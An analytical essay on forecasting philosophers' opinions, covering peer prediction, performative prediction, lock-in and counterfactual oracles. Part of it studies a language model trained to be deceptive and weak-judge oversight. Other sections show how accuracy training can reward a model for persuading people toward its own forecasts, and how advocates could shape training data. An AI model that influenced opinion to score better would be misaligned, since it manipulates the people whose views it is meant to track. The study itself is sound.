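Reciprocal scoring is simpler and needs no logarithms. It scores forecasters on how close they come to the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If that median is 25 percent and you forecast 30 percent, your penalty is (0.30 − 0.25)², or 0.0025. If you expect the other group to be trying to get the answer right, your best guess at their median is usually your own best estimate of the answer.

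Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring in 2021. In one experiment, people with a reciprocal incentive forecast about as accurately as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with neither incentive. In another experiment, superforecasters used the method to estimate how many Covid-19 deaths various policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly.

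The experiments show that the incentive can work when people share an idea of what a good forecast looks like. A 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, which also used reciprocal scoring, suggests that people without such a shared idea can keep disagreeing. After months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median subject expert put it at 6 percent. A participant could score well against either group without anyone learning which was closer to the truth. Philosophers are probably divided in a similar way.

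Self-resolving prediction markets apply the same idea to a sequence of traders. In the version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, each trader sees the current probability and can change it. After every trade, the market closes with some fixed chance. Most traders are then paid according to how much closer they moved the probability to the final one, and the last few get a flat fee. Suppose a trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Using the logarithmic scoring rule, their payment is

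q × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + (1 − q) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5)

where q is the final probability. They gain 0.061 if the market closes at 0.7 and lose 0.061 if it closes at 0.4.

The final probability is meant to be a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last trader has seen everyone's information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest trading is an equilibrium under their assumptions, and that proof is still the main argument for these markets. But if every trader expects the market to stay at 0.5, anyone who moves it to 0.6 expects to lose 0.020, even if they have good evidence. As with chained forecasts, a market that is never checked against a real outcome can settle on a wrong answer and stay there.

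### What philosophers think their colleagues think

Finding the surprisingly popular answer to a question requires people's own answers and their predictions of how others will answer, and philosophy has both. Bourget and Chalmers collected predictions alongside the 2009 PhilPapers Survey in a "metasurvey" of 727 respondents, 216 of whom belonged to the 99 departments in the main survey. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, they say they considered a prize for the best predictions but didn't want to encourage people to guess when they had no idea.

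The predictions were poor. Bourget and Chalmers found an average error of 14.8 percentage points among the 216, leaving out the "other" answers, which nearly everyone underestimated. On a question with two answers, that is like predicting an even split when the real one is 35 to 65. Philosophers outside the 99 departments did slightly worse, with an error of 16.7 points.

Many of the errors were also in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. Philosophers expected an even split on the analytic-synthetic distinction, but 71 percent of those who took a side accepted it. They expected 68 percent to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46 percent did.

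As an illustration, we can apply the surprisingly popular rule to the 21 questions with two answers. On 14 of them it selects the same answer as the majority, including atheism, moral realism and the view that some knowledge is independent of experience. On one question, about moral motivation, the average prediction was exactly right, so the rule selects nothing. It goes against the majority on the remaining six:

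| Surprisingly popular answer | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalism (reason is a source of knowledge in its own right) | 33.5% | 44.3% |
| Non-physicalism about the mind | 27.6% | 32.4% |
| Non-naturalism | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| Names refer by way of a descriptive meaning | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| A person doesn't survive teletransportation | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | 40.0% | 40.4% |

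Four of these depend on a gap of about one point, which is too small to mean anything. That leaves rationalism and non-physicalism as the only views the method would favor over the majority's. Even a five-point gap is hard to rely on. McCoy and Prelec describe a case in which 70 percent of people give the wrong answer and the average prediction of that share is 75 percent. The five-point difference is informative if everyone reasons perfectly. But if philosophers routinely misjudge each other's views by 15 points, for all sorts of reasons, it could easily be an accident.

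The questions with three answers, such as free will, are harder because more than one answer can be more popular than predicted. For these, Prelec and colleagues use a longer formula that compares how voters for each answer predicted the votes for the other answers. We can't apply it because the published metasurvey table gives only the average prediction for all respondents together.

### Do specialists agree with the method?

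The method is meant to pick up what a well-informed minority knows. Specialists in a philosophical question are an imperfect but reasonable stand-in for that minority, so we can check whether they favour the surprisingly popular answer more than other philosophers do. Bourget and Chalmers list the questions on which specialists and non-specialists differed most. Eight of these have two answers, and the predictions were off by several points on six of the eight.

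| Surprisingly popular answer | Other philosophers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is objective | 54% | 74% |
| Abstract objects, such as numbers, exist | 47% | 62% |
| Rationalism | 42% | 56% |
| A belief's justification can depend on things the believer isn't aware of | 65% | 49% |
| Laws of nature are more than regularities | 72% | 54% |
| Atheism | 87% | 21% |

Specialists favour the selected answer more than others do on three of the six questions and less on the other three, as we would expect if the method were unrelated to expertise. Six questions can't show much, and a field can attract people who already hold a certain view. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped the metasurvey would find hidden knowledge.

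### Do surprisingly popular views gain support?

If a minority has better evidence and that evidence gradually spreads, the surprisingly popular answer should gain support. A developer could then use current predictions as an early sign of later opinion. Comparing the predictions from the 2009 PhilPapers Survey with the 2020 results gives a crude check. The table shows seven of the 21 questions as examples.

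| Selected in 2009 | Gap between actual and predicted | Change at comparable departments by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is objective | 22.0 points | Wrong: the subjective view gained 3.6 |
| Divert the trolley | 19.5 | Wrong: lost 2.0 |
| Some knowledge is independent of experience | 17.2 | Right: gained 3.7 |
| Moral realism | 14.1 | Right: gained 3.5 |
| Atheism | 7.3 | Right: theism lost 2.1 |
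| Non-physicalism | 4.8 | Wrong: physicalism gained 0.9 |
| Classical logic | 4.7 | Wrong: lost 11.8 |

Three out of seven is no better than guessing. Most of the shifts are small enough to be chance, and changes to the 2020 form probably explain some of the results on the trolley and logic questions. A proper test would cover all 21 questions and adjust for the rise in "other" answers. Because only a couple of the selected answers were clear minority views, the data provide almost no evidence about the most important case, where a minority is right and the majority later adopts its view.

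The 2020 survey didn't repeat the metasurvey because, according to PhilPapers' discussion document, predictions would be less interesting now that the first results were well known. Any repeated survey has this problem. If philosophers remember the last result and repeat it as their prediction, the surprisingly popular answer will be whichever one has gained support since then. That trend is still useful to a forecaster, but anyone could calculate it from the two surveys without asking for predictions.

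### Different schools and shared mistakes

The idealised crowd starts from a common prior, and philosophers don't. Suppose that 60 percent of philosophers accept some view. Its supporters work in departments where nearly everyone agrees with them, and they predict 80 percent support. Its opponents work in mixed departments and correctly predict 60. The average prediction is then

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72 percent

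so the view is less popular than expected, and the method selects its rejection. Now suppose instead that the supporters work in mixed departments and predict 60 percent, and the opponents are the isolated ones and predict 40. The average prediction is 52 percent, and the method selects the view itself. Nobody's evidence about the view has changed, only their knowledge of the profession.

The method can reward a group for being better at predicting colleagues, and the metasurvey gives some reason to worry about this. Accuracy correlated most strongly with being younger (0.29), and also with having an American doctorate (0.21). Accurate predictors were also more likely to accept views whose popularity philosophers as a whole underestimated. This could be because those views were true and their supporters better informed, but we would see the same result if the views just happened to be popular,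 since people who use their own opinion to guess other people's are more accurate when their opinion is common.

Philosophers probably expected an even split on the analytic-synthetic distinction because Quine's attack on it is so famous. If so, the distinction is "surprisingly popular" because they overestimated how persuasive his essay had been, which has little to do with whether it was right.

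The method also can't correct a mistake that a whole profession makes, because there is no better-informed minority to find. It might have done better with eugenics in the 1920s, when some geneticists understood the arithmetic against it and probably knew that they were outnumbered. If supporters had expected near-unanimous agreement, opposition might have come out as surprisingly popular. Nobody asked biologists to predict each other's answers, so we can't tell.

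The most serious problem is that the method assumes people's votes depend on the truth. More people would say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were, because they could learn it from maps, textbooks and the state government. It is much less clear that more philosophers would accept compatibilism if it were true than if it were false. If the same arguments would have persuaded the same people either way, philosophers' predictions about each other contain no information about free will, even if they report them honestly. Someone who thinks philosophers do respond to good arguments can reject this objection, but the method provides no evidence for that view.

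### Using peer prediction to train language models

Peer prediction methods reward an answer for how well it helps predict other people's answers. They may be more useful for training language models than for surveying philosophers. An anonymous philosopher has little reason to lie in a survey, but training pushes a model toward whatever answers earn the reward, and developers often can't check those answers.

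In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues train a model on its own labels. The method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. For example, if the model has sensibly marked 50 solutions to maths problems as right or wrong, it can predict the mark for the 51st with confidence, but random marks would not help. On three tasks, including maths and a test of common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones.

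The method only finds distinctions already prominent to the model. When Wen and colleagues wanted a model to prefer poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems suggested that preference.

For philosophy, the bigger difficulty is that more than one set of answers can be coherent. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers' views cluster. Theism tends to go with belief in a non-physical mind and in free will that is incompatible with determinism, while atheism tends to go with physicalism. Within each cluster, the views are easy to predict from one another. A search for the most predictable set of labels could therefore produce either cluster, and would probably produce the one more common in the model's training text.

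*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), by Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen, is closer to the truth serum. In outline:

1. Two models, A and B, answer the same question.
2. A third model, the expert, estimates how probable B's answer is.
3. The expert reads A's answer and estimates again.
4. A's reward depends on how much its answer improved the expert's estimate.

For example, if the expert's probability for B's answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, A gains log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68 bits. An evasive answer would leave the probability at 0.5 and score zero.

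Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive. Retraining it with peer prediction restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. The usual approach, asking a model to judge the answers, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. A developer would also have to rely on a weaker grader if a system became better at philosophy than any available one. But the researchers needed questions with known answers to confirm that peer prediction worked.

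The results depend on the participants not making the same mistakes. If A and B are copies of one model, they may share an odd belief that the expert at first gives B only a 0.05 probability of expressing. After reading A's answer, the expert raises that probability to 0.9. A gains log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.05), or 4.2 bits, about six times as much as in the honest example, so training on this reward would strengthen the odd belief. If the expert shares the belief too, it expects the answer from the start and A gains nothing, but the process still can't correct the mistake.

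Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

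A developer can measure this overlap on questions with known answers, then give less weight to agreement between models that tend to make the same mistakes. This works for general knowledge and mathematics. In philosophy, the known answers are mostly refutations, such as Gettier's, and every current model has been trained on text about them. The developer would therefore be measuring shared mistakes on the questions models are least likely to get wrong.

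## What happens when forecasts change the opinion they predict?

Every scoring method so far assumes that philosophers never see the forecasts, but a developer might well publish them. Suppose a respected AI system predicts that by 2036 most philosophers will accept that insects have moral standing. Some readers would take the view more seriously, students might choose to write about it, and departments might want somebody to teach it. By 2036 the forecast would have helped cause the result it predicted. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts.

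### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the problem, he reasoned that a forecast can influence social events but not natural ones. A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast of rising prices can change what people buy.

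Two papers from 1954 examined forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll can draw voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward the loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both used the same theorem. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome that follows it, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P.

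When the forecast is a single percentage, a square chart can show why such a forecast exists. Forecasts from 0 to 100 run along the bottom, and outcomes from 0 to 100 run up the side. The curve R starts on or above the chart's diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast.

The correct public forecast can differ from the correct private one. Suppose 50 percent of philosophers would accept a view if nobody published a forecast, but contrarians react against published forecasts, so that a forecast of P percent leads to 60 − 0.5P percent support. Publishing a forecast of 50 percent would then lead to 35 percent support, while publishing a forecast of 40 percent would lead to 40 percent support and so be correct.

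The theorem doesn't help anyone find this number. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole curve R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) reports that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

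The curve might also have a break. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports an objection that real people rarely react as smoothly as the 1954 proofs require. For example, a view's opponents might ignore every forecast until one predicts a majority for the view, and then start to campaign. If support ends at 60 percent after any forecast below 50, and at 40 percent after any other, every possible forecast is wrong.

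Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a forecast, publishing it can make it come true even if it would otherwise have been wrong. Philosophy probably has both types. A student with no opinion on free will may adopt the most common one, but attacking a majority view is a good way to get published.

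### When a model's forecasts shape its own training data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They start from the fact that using a model changes the data that later arrives. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define three terms:

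- A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the outcomes that occur when people use that model.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the outcomes that its own use produces. Retraining it on those outcomes gives the same model back.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Each rival counts with the outcomes that the rival's own use would have produced.

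A simple formula shows what this could mean for philosophers:

later support = (1 − b) × support without a forecast + b × forecast

Here b measures how strongly the forecast pulls opinion, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete control. Suppose 30 percent of philosophers would accept a view without any forecast, and a model publishes a forecast of 60 percent. The table shows the results for different values of b.

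| b | Later support | Scored error | Distance from undisturbed support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 0.1 | 33% | 27 points | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 45% | 15 points | 30 points |
| 0.9 | 57% | 3 points | 30 points |

When b is 0.9, the survey result is 57 percent and the forecast looks excellent, even though it was 30 points off from what philosophers would have thought without the forecast.

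Retraining could correct this, but slowly. If the developer retrains the model after each survey to predict the latest result, its forecasts fall from 60 to 57, then 54.3, then 51.9. The only stable forecast is 30, and the gap to it shrinks by a tenth each round, so the model needs 33 rounds to come within a point of it. With a survey every ten years, that takes 330 years. If b is 0.5, the gap halves each round and the model needs five rounds.

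Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is how far the outcomes shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The other two describe the penalty: γ is the least that it curves around its lowest point, and β is the most that its slope can change when the parameters or the data do. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so in the example the condition is just that b is below 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

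Their theorem also assumes that a model produces the same outcomes whenever people use it, which is doubtful for opinion. Philosophers who came to accept a view because of a forecast may keep it and teach it to their students, so that 57 percent becomes the new starting point. The retrained forecast of 57 is then exactly right in every later survey. Retraining has settled after one round, 27 points from where opinion would have been without the forecasts.

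### From accuracy to influence

Suppose two versions of a model both forecast 60 percent, and one of them adds a persuasive essay that raises b from 0.5 to 0.9. Its error falls from 15 points to 3, so its squared penalty is 25 times smaller. Training would therefore reinforce persuasive writing, although nobody asked the model to persuade.

A forecaster who knew the undisturbed share exactly would gain nothing from the forecast's influence on opinion. If that share is 30 percent, a forecast of 30 has no error for any value of b. Influence reduces the error when the forecaster is unsure. If undisturbed support could be either 20 or 40 percent, the best forecast is still 30, which will miss by 10 points if nobody reacts to it but by only 1 point if b is 0.9.

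On yes-or-no questions, the forecast itself becomes distorted, because a proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This example adds invented numbers to Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin. A view has a 60 percent chance of winning a majority if nobody publishes a forecast, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 percent raises that chance by 0.3 points.

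| Published forecast | Chance that results | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (true if nobody published) | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The best-scoring forecast overstates the chance of a majority by 7.5 points. It scores best because it makes the majority more likely, and a more likely event is easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy therefore partly rewards making philosophers agree.

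Checking calibration wouldn't reveal whether a model was pushing opinion toward outcomes that are easier to predict. If people followed forecasts completely, a 50 percent forecast would create a 50 percent chance and a 95 percent forecast would create a 95 percent chance. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.25 and 0.0475. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states the general result that a predictor can be calibrated, in a very demanding sense, on outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is the expected loss on those outcomes. Training on the Brier score would favour the 95 percent forecast, or an equally scoring 5 percent forecast, over the 50 percent one, whether or not the philosophical view is any good.

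In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop ways to directly minimise performative risk, the loss a model incurs once its predictions have affected what it predicts. This makes sense for a decision-maker who only wants small losses, but a developer who wants to know where philosophical argument leads should avoid it, because it trains the model to influence opinion in ways that make its forecasts more accurate.

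A model might change philosophers' minds with a good new argument, which is how philosophers are supposed to change each other's minds. But its scored error would fall by the same amount if they just deferred to its forecast.

### How strong would the effect be?

Nobody appears to have measured b for philosophers. The results of Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey became well known, so if philosophers tended to join published majorities, the leading answers should have gained support by the 2020 survey. Among people who took both surveys, none of those answers gained much. This suggests a weak bandwagon effect at most, though there is no comparison group that never heard the results. Philosophers may also react differently to a forecast of change than to a report of current opinion.

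Besco (2016) ran a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans and found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. Those who often discussed their vote with others were especially sensitive to the polls, which is a little worrying for philosophy because philosophers discuss their views constantly.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who argued that the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options "made itself true" as traders began to use it. Traders can lose money by ignoring a formula that everyone else follows, but philosophers have much less to lose by ignoring a forecast of their field's consensus.

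AI systems can also shift opinion without forecasting anything. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey leaned that way. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. *Argument Collapse* (2026) cites further studies in which such systems affected beliefs and decisions, including how people voted.

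These experiments tested members of the public, often on questions they may have thought little about. Philosophers have already heard most of the arguments about free will, so an AI system would probably change their minds less on that question than on a new one such as insect consciousness.

The number of philosophers who use AI in their work also matters, but no good figures seem to exist. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, writes that a number of academic philosophers are actively embracing it in their research, some of them in the profession's "fanciest places". If he is right, AI's influence could be greater than one would expect from the number of users, because prestigious departments train many of the next generation of philosophers. One reply to his post predicts that AI will excel at testing a claim against many possible objections, which the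 reply considers a large part of what philosophers do.

Others strongly dislike the technology. *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, in Daily Nous, describes how a reader, Kelly Truelove, had ChatGPT predict philosophers' comments on PhilLit, an AI tool that finds and summarises philosophical writing. ChatGPT predicted a mix of curiosity, cautious optimism and doubts about reliability. The real comments ranged from enthusiasm to alarm about the future of philosophy. This is one forecast about one discussion, but the reaction suggests that some philosophers would trust a view less if an AI system predicted its success, and that many of them would be hermits in Palacio-Vera's sense.

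### Writing for the models

Advocates can also influence the model. Brazilek is a researcher at a group that studies how to make AI systems more compassionate. For *Assert, don't describe* (2026), Brazilek and Dunn wrote matched pairs of short passages about animals, with each pair differing in only one feature of style, such as confident or hesitant wording. For each of ten features, they trained a small, 1-billion-parameter model on 100 passages with the feature and, separately, on 100 without it. They measured how strongly each trained model preferred the pro-animal answer on 50 two-choice questions.

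Nine of the ten features made a significant difference. Confident claims, moral vocabulary and emotional words strengthened the preference, while hedging and concrete sensory description weakened it. The researchers advise anyone writing about animal welfare to assert a position, because the text may become training data.

The study isn't strong evidence that advocates can change a model's views. Both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before this training, and most trained versions of the smaller model ended up less favourable to animals than the original. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the effect of confident wording fell from 0.192 to 0.013 on the researchers' scale and was no longer significant. The largest commercial models learn from far more text, and 100 passages would be a tiny part of it.

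Campaigners tend to hedge less than philosophers. An advocacy group could publish thousands of pages stating flatly that most philosophers will reject meat-eating by 2040. If those pages raised a model's forecast, and the published forecast then persuaded some philosophers, the group would have changed expert opinion without offering an argument. Nobody seems to have tested whether planted predictions affect forecasts in this way.

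### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them, that this makes people more confident in those beliefs, and that the next model learns from these more confident people. Over time, this loop could entrench beliefs even if they are false.

In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person gets a new noisy measurement at every step, and one AI system combines what all the people currently believe. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. So they count the same evidence twice, and then the AI learns from the result. Whether this becomes a problem depends on

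(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. Each round trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by this number. If it is 0.9, an early mistake has almost no weight after 50 round trips. If it is 1.1, the mistake has 117 times its original weight, and the steady supply of new measurements can't correct it. Below 1, everyone eventually finds the true value. Above 1, everyone becomes certain of a false one.

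With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 if the people and the AI both give each other's beliefs more than a tenth of full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people probably give each belief less weight as the group grows. They also note that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data would work against lock-in. People in their model don't talk to each other, whereas philosophers do.

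They then ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by a small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised what the agents believed. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale.

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that groups of language model agents often settle on the majority's answer even when it is wrong. On questions where a correct minority could lose, it lost 71 to 100 percent of the time, and groups of 24 did no better than groups of 6. Simulated users who conform this readily will produce lock-in whether or not real users would, so simulations that use them tell us less about people than about language models.

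The only real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The results were mixed:

- Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. For one of these dates, other measures disagreed.
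- Among the most active 1 percent of users, new versions went with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. They recommend randomised trials, which AI companies could run most easily. Also, a user who asks about fewer subjects hasn't necessarily changed any opinion.

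Training a model to forecast philosophers' opinions would deliberately create a feedback loop. The model would learn from their survey answers, philosophers would read its forecasts, and their next answers would become new training data.

### Keeping forecasts secret

The simplest remedy is to seal each forecast until the survey is over. Training needs only the forecast and the outcome, so sealing is little trouble for the developer at that stage, but everyone who wanted the forecast in advance has to do without it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast about the spread of a disease, which can look wrong afterwards because it led governments to act. Sealing that forecast would have made it more accurate, but governments could not have used it to save lives. The paper also notes that a developer who never deploys a model avoids shifting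 the data but gives up the possibility of converging to a stable model.

Even with a sealed forecast, the model may change philosophers' opinions if they and their students use it every day to find articles and test arguments. Training on the forecast's score wouldn't directly reinforce what the model wrote in those conversations, but the survey would no longer show what philosophers would have thought without the model.

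### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a compromise that he called a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI system that only answers questions. For forecasts about philosophers, it could work like this:

1. The model makes a forecast, and a computer stores it before anyone reads it.
2. The computer draws a random number and seals the forecast with a probability of, say, 10 percent.
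3. If it seals the forecast, nobody sees it until the survey is complete, and then the developer scores it.
4. Otherwise the developer publishes the forecast and never scores it.

The model earns a reward only when nobody could have reacted to its forecast, so it gains nothing by persuading people. In the earlier example, a forecast of 60 percent would now be off by 30 points however convincing it was, and only a forecast of 30 percent would have no error.

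The design uses up questions quickly. Of 50 questions in a survey, only about five would produce a score. The developer could seal half of the 50, but could then publish only the other half. The developer would also have to seal whole subjects at a time, because a published forecast about fish could easily change opinion about insects. That would leave even fewer independent results.

The published forecasts are also slightly odd, because they predict what philosophers would believe if they hadn't read them. In the example with contrarians, the model would correctly learn to predict 50 percent, but the survey after publication would find 35 percent. Readers would have to adjust for their colleagues' reactions themselves, which is the difficulty that Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, wrote about.

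Choosing at random which forecasts to withhold would create an experiment that could measure b, the fraction of the gap between forecast and undisturbed opinion that publication closes. If published forecasts pull opinion toward them, outcomes will on average lie closer to the published forecasts than to the sealed ones. Suppose forecasts typically differ from undisturbed opinion by 10 points, b is 0.2, and other causes scatter the results by about 4 points. A developer would then need about 63 published and 63 sealed questions, all independent of each other, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. That is more questions than the 2020 PhilPapers Survey had.

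A much quicker experiment would show a forecast to a random half of a panel of philosophers and ask everyone for their own view a month later. If b is 0.3 and the forecast is 30 points above current support, support in the two halves should differ by about 9 points. With 480 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The experiment would miss slower effects, such as the forecast's influence on which topics students choose and whom departments hire.

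### Using the past

Backtests avoid the problem, since no philosopher in 1950 could read a forecast made today. But weak models, leaked text and the small number of independent shifts in opinion limit any backtest. The skill a backtest measures might also not last. A model could learn how twentieth-century philosophers changed their minds when they read and argued only with each other, and then have to forecast philosophers who consult a language model before they write.

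## Does predicting opinion reward insight or fashion?

A model could predict philosophers' opinions well by judging their arguments or by knowing which departments are hiring, and it would earn the same reward either way. Sealed forecasts and clean backtests can show that its predictions are accurate, but not which method it used.

### When later majorities are better evidence

Nobody had published a refutation of Ayer's revised criterion of meaning in 1946, but Church's was in print by the end of 1949. The main reason to expect later experts to have better opinions is that they have usually seen both their predecessors' arguments and the replies. This is also why predicting their opinions could take insight. Someone predicting in 1946 whether philosophers would still accept the criterion in 1956 had to look for counterexamples and judge whether a defender could answer them, as a philosopher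 would to decide whether the criterion was right.

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave a general reason to trust majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states his theorem for a choice between two answers, one of them correct. Everyone in a group has the same chance of picking the correct answer, that chance is above 50 percent, and whether one person is right is independent of whether anyone else is. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each person is right 55 percent of the time, the figures are:

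| Group size | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

This reasoning implausibly implies that today's majority is almost always right. If each of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the 2020 PhilPapers Survey had an independent 55 percent chance of being right, the majority would be wrong on about one question in 100,000, and later philosophers would have almost nothing to correct.

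The assumption that philosophers judge independently fails because they read the same articles and learn the same methods, so a misleading argument tends to mislead many of them at once. Secret ballots don't solve this, because people who never influence each other can still have learned from the same source.

The encyclopedia also describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which shared evidence sometimes favours the wrong answer, though no more often than the right one. The chance that the majority is right still rises as the group grows, but only up to the chance that the evidence favours the right answer plus half the chance that it favours neither.

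A large profession is therefore about as reliable as the arguments it shares, and a later majority is better evidence if the arguments available by then are more likely to favour the truth. Suppose the majority is right 60 percent of the time in 2026 and 75 percent of the time in 2050. Let x be the share of questions on which only the later majority is right, and y the share on which only the earlier one is. Then

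x − y = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

so x is always larger than y. If y is 5 percent, x is 20 percent, and the later majority is right in four out of five disagreements.

Deference can undo this advantage. In one classic model, each person copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose people copy the leader a quarter of the time, and both the leader and those who judge alone are right 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 0.75 × 60 = 45 percent of the others are right, so the majority is wrong too. However large the profession, its majority is then right only about 60 percent of the time, as often as the leader. If people copied the leader less than a sixth of the time, the majority of a large profession would almost always be right.

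Adding people to a group can also make its majority less accurate. Three specialists who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority 90 percent of the time. Adding two people who guess at random lowers that to 82 percent.

A later majority could be worse evidence than a present one if philosophers in 2050 defer more than they do now. Discussion gives each person more arguments to judge from, but it also makes people's judgements more alike.

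### How much of the score insight can earn

Even if later opinion is better evidence, training to predict it might mostly reward something other than judging arguments well. Suppose the change in opinion on a typical question over a decade has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The no-change baseline then has an average squared error of 16. Suppose also that the quality of the arguments explains 10 percent of the variation in these changes, that hiring, retirement and prestige explain 40 percent, and that the rest is unpredictable. These shares are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

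| Forecaster | Average squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.0 | 0 |
| Perfect judge of arguments | 14.4 | 0.10 |
| Rough model of cohorts and prestige (captures half their effect) | 12.8 | 0.20 |
| Perfect model of cohorts and prestige | 9.6 | 0.40 |
| Perfect at both | 8.0 | 0.50 |

A perfect judge of arguments removes at most 10 percent of the squared error, because the other 90 percent is unrelated to the arguments. A rough sociological model, which a developer could build from staff lists and dates of birth, removes twice as much.

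Insight still improves predictions here, but only slightly. A model that already understands cohorts perfectly can cut its error from 9.6 to 8.0 by also judging arguments perfectly. With the few noisy survey results available, training might never produce this improvement.

The causes overlap. If good arguments mainly persuade students, a forecaster who surveys doctoral students will capture much of their effect without reading the arguments.

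Longer horizons might favour insight. Suppose good arguments push opinion in the same direction every decade, while fashions change at random. The variation due to arguments then grows with the square of the number of decades, T, while the variation due to fashion grows only in proportion to T. If arguments explain 10 percent of the variation over one decade, their share over T decades is

T² ÷ (T² + 9T) = T ÷ (T + 9)

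which is 31 percent after four decades and 53 percent after ten. But no developer can wait that long.

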